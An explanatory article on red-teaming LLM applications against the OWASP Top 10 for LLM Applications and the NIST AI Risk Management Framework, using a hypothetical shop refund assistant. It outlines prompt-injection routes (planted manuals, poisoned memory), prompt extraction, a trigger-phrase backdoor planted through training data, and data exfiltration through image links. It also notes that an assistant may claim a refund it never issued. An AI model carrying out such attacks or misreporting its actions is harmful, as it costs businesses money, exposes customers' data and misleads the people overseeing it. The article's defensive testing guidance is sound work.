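# Structured red-teaming of AI systems against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

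## What it means to red-team a deployed language-model system

Red-teaming is an authorised, organised attempt to make a system fail in ways that an attacker or an ordinary user could cause. Companies now red-team software they build on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to continue the text they receive by training on very large collections of text. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, describes the method as attacking a model to see whether it can produce harmful content. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University defines it more broadly as a way of discovering flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and adds that practice varies widely and few standards exist.

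Some of that variation comes from what is being tested. Companies usually give customers an LLM application rather than a bare model. The application combines the model with instructions, data sources, tools and a user interface, and many of the failures that matter arise from how these parts interact.

### The parts of an LLM application

An online shop's customer-service assistant is an example of a deployed language-model system. The shop's developers write its system instructions, a page of text that sets the assistant's tone and rules. One rule lets it refund up to £50 without asking staff. A document store holds the returns policy and product manuals. A memory keeps notes from earlier conversations with each customer, and a refund tool, a small piece of ordinary code, sends money back to a customer's card.

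When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the application first searches the document store for relevant passages, a step called retrieval. It combines these passages with the system instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the notes in memory and the customer's message, and sends everything to the model as one text. The model may output a reply or a request, in a fixed format, to run the refund tool for a specific order and amount. If the output is a refund request, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A system that takes actions through tools like this, often over many steps, is an agent. The customer sees only the conversation; everything else the model reads is its hidden context.

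Several of these channels carry text that the shop did not write and cannot vouch for.

| Channel into the model | Who can put text there | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Anyone who opens the chat window | The assistant grants a refund that the rules forbid |
| Document store | Staff, suppliers who send manuals, customers whose reviews the shop stores | Text that an outsider planted changes the answers other customers get |
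| Memory | The assistant, from what customers told it earlier | A false note from one conversation shapes the next |
| Tool results | Whoever controls the data that the tool fetches, such as a courier's delivery note | The assistant acts on a command inside the note |
| System instructions and tool descriptions | The shop's developers and the makers of outside tools | The assistant reveals confidential rules, or a tampered description misdirects it |

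The system can cause effects in fewer ways: through its reply, which a customer's browser may display with working links; through the refund tool; and through new entries in memory. *AI security testing*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), tells testers to list every such input, tool and data source before attacking.

The £50 limit shows why the list is useful. Payment code that checks the amount will reject a £500 request, but if the limit exists only in the system instructions, nothing stops the request once the model has produced it. OWASP's guide does not treat a control that exists only in the system instructions as a real barrier, and it has testers send improper requests directly to the code behind the tool, bypassing the model. For the same reason, it counts a search as a failure if it returns one customer's records during another customer's conversation,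 even if the model does not repeat them.

### Why one input can give different outputs

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, and the application usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Each choice affects the ones after it, so the same message can lead to a refusal in one run and a refund in another. The data available to the model can also change between runs, for example if the shop adds a manual or the application saves a new note to memory.

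A single trial is weak evidence. If an attack succeeds on average once in twenty attempts, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing it, while an attacker can keep trying. OWASP's guide therefore calls for running each test repeatedly and reporting a rate instead of a single pass or fail, with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the system customers use. Long conversations need separate tests because a model that follows a rule in the first exchange may break it by the tenth.

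### Direct and indirect prompt injection

When a web shop looks up a customer's name in a database, a careful programmer sends the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives its instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved manual in one sequence of text. Developers can label the segments and train the model to give system instructions priority, but the model only learns a tendency to do so. It holds most of the time, but a skilful or lucky input can overcome it.

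Prompt injection exploits this weakness with input that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types this input into the conversation, as when a customer of the shop tries to persuade the assistant to exceed its refund limit.

Indirect prompt injection arrives in material that the application fetches, such as a document, a web page or the result of a tool. Someone could hide a command to the assistant in a product manual and send the manual to the shop. When a customer later asks about that product, the application retrieves the passage and adds it to the model's input, and the assistant may follow the command with whatever permissions it has in that customer's conversation. CSET gives the example of an assistant that can read and send a company's email and follows hidden instructions to pass private data to outsiders.

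Direct and indirect prompt injection call for different estimates of likelihood. When attackers can write to the assistant directly, testers following OWASP's guide assume the attackers already know the published attacks, and so rate an attempt as likely. With indirect injection, likelihood depends on whether an attacker can find a way into the data and alter it unnoticed. To measure that, a tester has to add the test document through a route an outsider would really have, such as a shared folder or a comment on a support ticket, and then check whether it reaches the model. Pasting the text into the chat window would show only how the model reacts to it.

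### How red-teaming differs from other tests

The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from war games to cybersecurity and then to finding security vulnerabilities and safety harms in AI. CSET compares it to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope; if it fears a swindler who persuades an employee to open the door, it supplies personnel files instead, because lockpicks would arouse suspicion. The bank has to choose between them, which limits what the exercise can find. Its choice rests on what security specialists call a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what access, and what they want.

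Penetration testing is the practice most similar to red-teaming. Penetration testers try to break into conventional software, and at the shop they would test the login page, the payment server and the program that opens uploaded files. These flaws usually reproduce on every attempt, and a programmer can usually fix them in code. OWASP's guide treats penetration testing as separate from testing the model's behaviour but recommends doing both on an agent, since an attacker can combine a flaw in a server with a weakness in the model.

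A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs. It is easy to repeat and useful for comparing two models, or one model before and after an update. However, CSET points out that a static set of prompts may miss what happens over several turns of conversation, and that it covers new attacks only if someone updates it, which doesn't happen for many existing tools. A general benchmark also doesn't test features specific to one application, such as a shop's refund tool. A human red-teamer can test these features and change approach after a partial refusal. Many exercises combine the two methods, starting with a standard collection of attacks and adapting them to the application.

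Companies also check that a system does its ordinary job, for instance that the assistant quotes the right deadline for returns. OWASP's guide calls this performance validation, and it helps with security by revealing whether someone has tampered with the model or its training data. Finally, companies monitor the live system. This catches real attackers, though possibly after they have taken money. Monitoring also affects how a company interprets red-team results. Under OWASP's guide, a company may accept the risk of an attack that succeeds but sets off an alarm, if staff would respond in time. The company can only judge this if the red team attacks through the same filters and detectors that protect the real assistant.

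These boundaries are looser in practice. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of case studies and research, had to ask what definition of red-teaming each exercise used and what counted as success. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes widening the term to include scrutiny of an organisation's governance and of the assumptions behind a design, and describes red-teaming as only a small part of the tools that AI safety and security need.

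There is more agreement that the work extends beyond security in the narrow sense. OWASP's *Red Teaming & Evaluation* project covers bias and user trust as well as security vulnerabilities. Some failures involve no attacker. In one of CSET's threat models, a general chatbot gives false legal advice to people without legal training, who may then act on it in court and be fined. In a milder case, the shop's assistant invents a generous returns policy, and a customer may hold the shop to it. The red team would record this as a failure too.

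### What OWASP and NIST each supply

OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for a list of ten security risks in web applications. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications is a similar list for software built on language models. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the list as community-maintained, with each entry documenting a risk, ways attackers might exploit it, and defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that the third edition, released in August 2026, ranked prompt injection first despite relatively few recorded incidents. OWASP recommends applying the list to any system that runs on a language model.

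The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary framework that divides an organisation's handling of risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A companion document, the Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber lists the AI RMF among the sources that emphasise red-teaming.

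An assessment can use both the OWASP list and the NIST framework because they serve different needs. Suppose a sentence planted in a manual causes a shop's AI assistant to pay out a refund. The OWASP list gives the weakness a name that engineers elsewhere will recognise and points to known defences. The NIST framework helps the shop organise decisions that the list does not settle, such as who is responsible for the assistant, how much loss the shop will accept, and who may switch off the refund tool.

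### The Binance theft and the course of an assessment

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Binance's account, summarised in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), the attackers took over an engineer's computer through a sham job interview, then used one of the company's internal AI tools from that computer to compromise two colleagues' machines. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

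How much AI mattered in the Binance theft is in dispute. Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element and that no other step needed a model. Other specialists suspect that the thieves used AI themselves to research targets and deceive employees, but Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, notes that nobody has confirmed this. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, though he took its speed as a sign that the hackers had AI's help. The published sequence of events also does not establish that anyone used prompt injection on the internal tool. Segal's useful point for a company that runs such tools is that an attacker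 using an employee's computer may gain access to whatever the assistant can reach, and this holds whether or not the thieves used AI themselves. A test that assumed every internal user was honest would not have examined that route.

An assessment begins with a plan, which includes assumptions of this kind. The shop and its red team agree on which parts of the assistant are open to attack, which attackers to imitate and what would count as harm. The team then attacks the assistant, repeating and recording each attempt. A judge, which may be a person but is often a fixed rule or another model, determines which attempts succeeded. The team sorts each documented weakness, or finding, into the OWASP and NIST categories and scores its severity. The report then goes to the managers, who must decide whether the assistant keeps its refund tool.

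## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and how it is compiled

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026. The first edition came out in 2023 and the second, labelled 2025, in November 2024. Hundreds of security specialists contributed to the new edition. A month after its release, OWASP (2026) announced that it had passed 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours.

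Each entry's identifier combines its rank with the edition year. Eight of the ten entries changed rank in 2026, so a number without a year can refer to the wrong risk. For example, LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition and is unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. The 2025 numbers below match the list in Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*.

| 2026 number | Entry | 2025 number | Change in rank |
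|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt injection | LLM01:2025 | None |
| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02:2025 | None |
| LLM03:2026 | Excessive agency | LLM06:2025 | Up 3 |
| LLM04:2026 | Supply chain | LLM03:2025 | Down 1 |
| LLM05:2026 | Data and model poisoning | LLM04:2025 | Down 1 |
| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded consumption | LLM10:2025 | Up 4 |
| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | LLM09:2025 | Up 2 |
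| LLM08:2026 | Hidden context exposure | LLM07:2025, as "System Prompt Leakage" | Down 1 |
| LLM09:2026 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08:2025 | Down 1 |
| LLM10:2026 | Improper output handling | LLM05:2025 | Down 5 |

Some trade summaries get the order wrong. The table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* puts output handling sixth and unbounded consumption tenth, but the article's text describes output handling as falling to tenth. SC Media's article, produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the order shown here. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) has the right order but calls excessive agency the biggest climb, although unbounded consumption rose further.

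Older documents may also use names that have since disappeared. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells red-teaming software, traces the entries back to 2023. Model theft was a separate entry then and now falls under unbounded consumption. OWASP split another entry from that list, insecure plugin design, between excessive agency and supply chain. In 2026 the project again widened existing entries and added none, reasoning that thin new categories would fragment the list.

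### The ten entries, applied to the shop's assistant

The 2026 entry for prompt injection (LLM01:2026) covers more than typed text. An instruction can sit in an image, an audio track or the assistant's own memory, and one that reaches memory or the document store can affect every later conversation that draws on it. At the online shop, a tester might submit a product manual containing a harmless instruction, such as to mention a made-up brand, and then ask about the product from another customer's account. The injection has worked if the assistant mentions the brand in runs with the planted manual in the document store and never in runs with the clean version. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a training company's guide for testers, particularly recommends escalating effects that carry over into a later session.

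According to HackerDNA, OWASP begins its advice on prevention by admitting that no reliable method exists. In this edition, OWASP recommends checking before launch for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent's combined ability to read private data, take in text from outsiders and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the most damaging route of attack. The shop's assistant has all three because it reads customer records, retrieves suppliers' manuals and writes replies that may contain working links.

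Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02:2026) occurs when confidential data reaches an unauthorised channel. Such channels include the assistant's replies, logs, the values that the model passes to a tool, and response times, from which an outsider may infer what the system holds. A tester could create a fictitious customer with a unique address, then look for that address in other customers' conversations and in logs open to staff who have no right to see it. Finding it in either place proves a leak without exposing a real person. HackerDNA observes that most real leaks have ordinary causes, such as a retrieval system connected to a shared drive full of documents that nobody meant to include. Models can also leak data they memorised in training. OWASP cites an attack from November 2023 that extracted more than 10,000 memorised training examples from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo for about $200.

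Excessive agency (LLM03:2026) lets a misled or mistaken model do damage. Infosecurity Magazine lists OWASP's three main causes as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. At the shop, the refund tool might also be able to change delivery addresses, its database account might be able to delete orders, or large refunds might go through without staff approval. A tester can find the first two faults by reading the tool descriptions and the account's permissions, before sending the assistant any messages. To check for the third, the tester can request a large test refund and look for it in the payment system's records. The assistant's reply is not enough evidence, because a model can say it has issued a refund without running the tool.

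OWASP's remedy is to give agents fewer tools and narrower permissions. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told the software security firm ReversingLabs that this may leave an AI system less secure, because it needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps. In the same article, Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth argued that nobody can guarantee a model won't be fooled, but ordinary code can enforce limits on what a fooled model can reach. Hayes's argument is stronger for a refund tool, because the shop loses little by capping refunds in its payment code, and an assistant doesn't need power over payments to detect or report a fault.

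Supply chain (LLM04:2026) covers what the shop obtains from others: the model, the data behind it, the software that converts and runs it, and adapters, which are small files that adjust a model's behaviour. The 2026 entry adds model files that differ from their descriptions. Documentation cannot guarantee where a model came from, so a tester compares the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one its publisher issued. A mismatch is evidence that the shop is running a different file from the one it chose. The shop's programmers can also install a bad component by accident. Coding assistants often invent plausible names for software packages, and in what OWASP calls "slopsquatting", attackers register packages under those names and wait for someone to install them.

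Data and model poisoning (LLM05:2026) is the corruption of data that shapes the system, from the model's original training data to the shop's document store. If the shop trains its model further on old customer conversations, someone who had planted enough of them might teach the model to approve any refund request that contains a certain phrase. This backdoor would stay dormant until the phrase appeared, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably miss it. The tester needs to examine where the conversations came from, who could edit them and what changed between versions. Suspicious records show that someone had the opportunity to poison the model, but to show that those records changed it, the team would have to compare it with one trained without them. The shop cannot patch a poisoned model like ordinary software and has to retrain or replace it.

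Testers cannot rule out supply chain or poisoning problems just by chatting with the assistant. Testing for either requires access to how the shop built the system, including its stored model files and the route by which new data enters. Respan advises teams to sort the entries at the start by the access each one needs, and to label any category they could not reach as untested. Otherwise, readers may mistake a week of chat testing that finds no backdoor for proof that the model has none.

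Unbounded consumption (LLM06:2026) occurs when an application lets people trigger computation without adequate limits. An attacker can spend almost nothing to send a message that is expensive to answer. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, and that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget even without an attacker. A limit on the number of messages therefore gives weak protection. The tester measures how many model calls a single message can trigger and how much money it can use up, then checks whether a spending cap stops it. The evidence is in the usage and billing records. Because the test spends the shop's money, HackerDNA tells testers to agree on limits in writing first.

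Misinformation (LLM07:2026) is false, incomplete or unsupported output that is credible enough for a person or another program to act on. The 2023 edition called this entry "Overreliance", which placed the fault with users who trusted the model too much. The entry now also covers errors that no user reads. For example, the shop's assistant might misread a courier's note, conclude that a parcel arrived and close the customer's complaint. A tester can ask questions that the returns policy answers, compare the replies with the policy, and trace what the application did with the wrong ones. A finding should include the false statement, the document that contradicts it and any action that followed.

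Hidden context exposure (LLM08:2026) replaces the narrower "System Prompt Leakage" and covers all of the hidden context, not only the system instructions. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of it. The seriousness of an exposure depends on its contents. The shop loses nothing if the assistant reveals only that it should be polite. Revealing a database password would be serious, and so would revealing the exact format of a refund request, which would help an attacker prepare the next attack. SecureFlag, a security training company, says the real fault is the underlying mistakes, such as storing credentials in the instructions or relying on the model to enforce critical rules. The tester also has to check the extracted text against the developers' copy, since a model may invent convincing instructions when asked for them.

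The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09:2026) concerns the search step in retrieval. Many applications convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. They convert the customer's question the same way and fetch the passages closest to it. Attacks on this search can work even when the stored text contains no instructions. The risk is clearest when several companies share an index. If the shop rents its document store from a supplier that also serves a rival, the software may search both companies' documents before it checks permissions. The number of results or the response time may then reveal something about the rival's files, even if the shop never receives one. A tester would put a distinctive document in a second test account and measure whether searches from the first account change. Search logs that list the document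 among the candidates would be stronger evidence. Conventional flaws in access checks increase the risk, and OWASP cites one in Milvus and one in RAGFlow, each with a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10.

Improper output handling (LLM10:2026) means passing a model's output to another program unchecked. If the shop's website displays replies as raw web code, a customer's browser may run a script that the model produced. To test this, the tester gets the assistant to output a harmless script and records whether the browser runs it. The 2026 entry also covers display software that automatically loads images from addresses in a reply, because an attacker could use the address to send data out. The entry fell from fifth place to tenth, which does not mean that the danger has shrunk. Advait Patel, a site reliability engineer who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that other entries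 had simply become more urgent. HackerDNA adds that web developers already know how to fix this fault.

### Votes and incident records

Specialists' votes alone decided the order of earlier editions. For 2026, the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and that 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail. The vote counted for about 75% of the final ranking and the incident data for about 25%. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they see the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to overturn it. They say the incident data can still move an entry by a tier when it differs widely from the vote.

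The order depends on both the weights and how the project put votes and incidents on a common scale. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, so its incident rank was eleventh at best. If the project had averaged ranks, prompt injection's weighted rank would have been at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and an entry that came second on both measures would have finished ahead of it with a weighted rank of 2. Sensitive information disclosure seems to have been in roughly that position, yet it finished behind prompt injection. The project therefore probably combined something other than ranks, perhaps vote scores in which prompt injection had a very large lead. If so, its first place depends on the size of that lead.

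Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency each ranked similarly in the vote and the incident record, which helped lift excessive agency to third. The largest gap was for misinformation, which ranked near the top in the incident record but near the bottom in the vote. It finished seventh because the vote carried three-quarters of the weight. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) suggests that the gap arose because security specialists think mainly about attackers, while the most damaging failures in the record involved no attacker: the model was wrong and something downstream relied on it. Invicti similarly suspects that many teams still judge the risk by how people used language models before their output drove other software.

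The choice of databases could also explain some of this gap. Databases of AI harms are built to collect events such as a chatbot giving costly false advice, and victims can often spot these errors and complain. A count of incidents also does not measure how much damage each one did. The record is therefore a good reason to test the shop's assistant for false answers more thoroughly than seventh place might suggest, but it does not show that false answers cost companies more than attacks do.

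### Why so few injection incidents appear in the record

OWASP attributes the low number of injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This is plausible, since a company that blocks an attack has no breach to disclose, and prompt injection is the oldest and best-known risk specific to language models. Invicti also takes the low count as a sign that defences are working.

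It is harder to reconcile with OWASP's view that nobody can reliably prevent injection. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Both statements could be true if the effective defences are outside the model. An injection might manipulate the shop's assistant without losing the shop any money, because the payment code rejects the refund. The low count would then be evidence that limits on agents work, but not of how often injections manipulate models.

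Sensitive information disclosure is another problem for the explanation, because companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet leaks rank high in the incident record. Defences may work better against injection than against leaks, but OWASP would need a separate measure of how well they work to show it. Without one, anyone could use the same argument to explain away a low count for any risk that specialists fear.

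Labelling could produce the same gap. Injection is often the first step towards another harm. If a planted note makes the assistant reveal a customer's address, whoever records the incident may file it as a data leak. If the note triggers a refund, they may file it as excessive agency. Public notices of software flaws have no standard field for whether a language model was involved, and the usual categories describe faults in code. A classifier that gave each record one label could therefore find few injections even if they were common.

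Many incidents may also never become public. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products that many organisations use, whereas the shop's assistant is a private system. If an injection cost the shop £400, the owners would have little reason to announce it. They might not even recognise it, because proving an injection requires the text the model read, which the shop may not have kept. Some of the 1,075 records with too little detail to classify could be injections for the same reason.

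It is also possible that criminals rarely use prompt injection because older methods, such as the sham job interview in the Binance theft, work well.

Companies could test the defence effect with their own logs. If OWASP is right, well-defended systems should show many attempts and few successes, while weaker systems facing similar attackers should show more successes. A red team could run the same attacks on a copy of the shop's assistant with its protections on and then off. A large difference would show that defences can keep incidents down, but not that real attackers are trying. OWASP could also have people reread a sample of its 6,639 classified incidents and note how each one began. If many of the leaks and unauthorised actions began with an injection, the way incidents were labelled would explain much of the shortage.

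Prompt injection currently ranks first because specialists judge that it should. They have a good technical reason, since a model reads trusted and untrusted text in one sequence. But the rank doesn't measure how often anyone will attack the shop's assistant this way, so the shop has to estimate that from its own exposure.

### The separate list for agents

OWASP limits the LLM list to models that serve as components of an application. When a model acts as an agent, calling tools, keeping memory between sessions and affecting other systems, OWASP refers readers to its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. That list includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes the division as between systems that generate content and systems that act autonomously.

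The LLM and agentic lists overlap. Excessive agency is about actions, yet it ranks third on the LLM list, and both its entry and the one for unbounded consumption refer to the agentic list. OWASP advises using the two lists together for cases near the boundary. Mend.io suggests deciding by whether each component can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. The shop's assistant issues refunds, remembers customers and saves new notes, so it needs both lists. An assistant that only answered questions from the returns policy could use the LLM list alone.

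The agentic list can change what the team investigates. Suppose a customer plants a false note in the assistant's memory and the note leads to improper refunds in three later conversations. Under the LLM list, the team would record the injection that created the note and the excessive permissions of the refund tool. Under the agentic list's memory poisoning category, the team would also investigate how long the note lasted and what else the assistant did because of it.

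### Cisco's criticism and the purpose of the list

Cisco has criticised lists of this kind as narrow and hard to turn into controls. Both complaints have some merit. The LLM list ranks security risks and has no separate entry for treating some customers unfairly, which OWASP covers in its AI Testing Guide. Its categories are also very broad. The shop's developers can make the payment code reject refunds above £50, but they cannot finish a task as broad as "prevent prompt injection". The entries do offer practical measures, such as spending caps and narrower permissions, but someone still has to decide where each one belongs in the application.

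The usual reply is that the list, which OWASP calls "a standard awareness document", was never meant to be a set of controls. For ordinary web applications, OWASP publishes a much longer companion, the Application Security Verification Standard, which lists specific controls to check. In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which deals with enforcing limits on agents while they run. The list's 2026 edition also includes an appendix linking its entries to nine other frameworks.

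This defence is fair, but many organisations use the list for more than awareness. OWASP has no legal authority, yet Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat its publications as a baseline. The list sets no pass mark. A buyer who requires a supplier to test against it also has to specify which tests to run and what results would be acceptable.

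## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and where red-teaming fits in it

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* deals with the decisions that the OWASP list leaves to each organisation. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. The framework is voluntary and not specific to any industry.

### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST defines risk as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A red team usually supplies only part of this. Suppose testers get the shop's assistant to issue a wrongful £50 refund in 10 of 200 attempts. The 5% success rate is the probability that an attempt works, but the shop's losses also depend on how many attempts customers make. If they make 40 a month, the shop can expect to lose about £100 a month. If a method spreads online and they make 4,000, it can expect to lose about £10,000.

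The framework's *Executive Summary* also describes a trustworthy AI system. Such a system is valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job accurately and consistently. It is also safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable, so that people can understand how it works and what its output means; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias under control. These aims can conflict. If the shop stores everything its assistant reads, investigators can trace an injection to the document that carried it, but the shop holds more personal data that someone could steal. NIST expects an organisation to measure both sides of such a trade-off and let managers choose.

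### The four functions

The framework's main part, the Core, divides the four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. MEASURE 2.7, for example, is the seventh subcategory in the second category of the Measure function. Each subcategory describes a result and leaves the method open. MAP 1.5 reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST's *AI RMF Core* warns against treating the contents as a checklist, and organisations may select the parts that suit their resources.

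| Function | Categories and subcategories | What the organisation does | At the online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 and 19 | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff | Names the executive who answers for the assistant |
| Map | 5 and 18 | Describes the system, its setting and the people it could affect | Lists the refund tool, the suppliers' manuals and the likely cost of errors |
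| Measure | 4 and 22 | Tests the system, monitors it and checks the tests themselves | Attacks a copy of the assistant and records the results |
| Manage | 4 and 13 | Ranks the risks, responds to them and prepares for incidents | Caps refunds in the payment code and decides who may switch off the tool |

The shop can drop the project during Map, before any testing. Once it understands what the assistant would do and whom it could harm, it should be able to make a first decision about whether to build it. Under MANAGE 2.1, organisations also consider alternatives that do not use AI. For refunds, an ordinary web form might be enough.

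Govern runs through the other three functions. NIST expects most organisations to set up governance, start mapping, and then move to Measure or Manage, but it allows any order and wants them to repeat the process. If a red team shows that a planted manual can misdirect the assistant, the shop goes back to Map and adds suppliers to the list of people who can influence it. The shop then decides, under Govern, who checks new manuals.

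### The subcategories that use red-team results

NIST does not mention red-teaming in the Core. It refers more broadly to test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and red-teaming is one way to do part of that work. The Playbook, a companion set of voluntary suggestions, recommends red-team exercises under MEASURE 2.7. The results of one exercise can also be used for several other subcategories.

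Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation chooses how to measure the risks it identified in Map, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks that it "will not – or cannot –" measure. A report should give the reason for each omission, because a manager can fix some of them with a larger budget. For example, the shop could test the assistant in Polish but may decide not to pay for it, whereas it cannot rule out a hidden backdoor in a model whose training data it has never seen. For risks that current methods measure badly, MEASURE 3.2 has the organisation consider other ways to track them, such as reviewing customer complaints.

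MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessments to involve internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers "and/or independent assessors". The shop can therefore use its own security staff, provided they did not build the assistant. NIST says elsewhere in the Core that independent review can reduce bias and conflicts of interest, but it does not require an outside firm. The organisation need only consult users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".

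MEASURE 2.6, on safety, has the most demanding wording. Before deployment, the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly outside the limits of its knowledge. The framework's definition of safety covers danger to property as well as to life, health and the environment. A red team can test safe failure directly, for example by cutting the assistant's connection to the order database in the middle of a refund and checking whether the assistant passes the customer to staff or invents an order status. Unsafe behaviour would refute a claim of safety, but safe behaviour would support the claim only for the conditions the team tried.

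MEASURE 2.7 covers security and resilience, and most findings about prompt injection belong there. According to myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, a resilient system can withstand unexpected events or degrade "safely and gracefully" when necessary. MEASURE 2.10 covers privacy, so the team would record a finding there if one customer's address appeared in another customer's conversation.

Both subcategories have weaker wording than MEASURE 2.6. They require an organisation to evaluate security, examine privacy risk and document what it finds, but they don't require the results to meet any standard. On a literal reading, the shop would satisfy MEASURE 2.7 by carefully documenting that most attacks on its assistant succeed. Someone still has to compare that result with a limit and decide what to do, which other parts of the framework provide for.

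The limit comes from risk tolerance, which the framework describes as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation decides and documents its tolerance, and under GOVERN 1.3 it matches the amount of risk management to that tolerance. A red team can use the tolerance only if a test result could exceed it, which rules out statements like "We take customer safety seriously". The shop could set its tolerance at £500 a month in wrongful refunds and zero disclosures of one customer's address to another.

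The organisation makes this decision under the Manage function. It first determines whether deployment should go ahead (MANAGE 1.1), then ranks the documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources (MANAGE 1.2). For high-priority risks, MANAGE 1.3 lists four possible responses. The shop could mitigate the refund risk by capping payments in code, transfer it through insurance, avoid it by removing the tool, or accept it. Under MANAGE 1.4, the shop documents the risk that remains for its customers and for any company that buys the system from it.

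Two more subcategories concern the quality of the evidence. Under MEASURE 2.3, an organisation measures performance in conditions similar to real use, so a test of the model alone would be poor evidence about the shop's assistant. Under MEASURE 2.13, it evaluates the testing methods themselves. For example, if another model judges which attacks succeeded, the shop should check a sample of its verdicts.

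### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the general framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST developed the Generative AI Profile under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and released it on 26 July 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still lists the Profile among the framework's resources.

The Profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for managing them. Several of these risks are not on the 2026 OWASP list.

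| Risk in the Profile | What it covers | Counterpart in the 2026 OWASP list |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None |
| Confabulation | False output that the system presents with confidence | Yes |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime | None |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data | Yes |
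| Environmental impacts | Resources that companies use to train and run models | None |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Unequal treatment of groups, and output that becomes too uniform | None |
| Human-AI configuration | People who rely on a system too much, distrust it without reason or grow attached to it | Partial |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including large disinformation campaigns | Partial |
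| Information security | Attacks on the system, and help for people who attack other systems | Yes, for attacks on the system |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets | Partial |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent | None |
| Value chain and component integration | Faults in models, data and software from other companies | Yes |

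Some summaries use older names. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group, lists "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization", a title from the April 2024 draft.

Five of the Profile's twelve risks have no OWASP counterpart because OWASP ranks weaknesses in an application, while these five concern what people produce with a model or how its use affects others. An assistant might answer one customer abusively, or give worse help to customers who write in imperfect English, without any attacker or security flaw. Testers working only from the OWASP list would have no cue to look for either problem. Conversely, none of the Profile's risks is specifically about a model with too much power to act, which OWASP ranks third.

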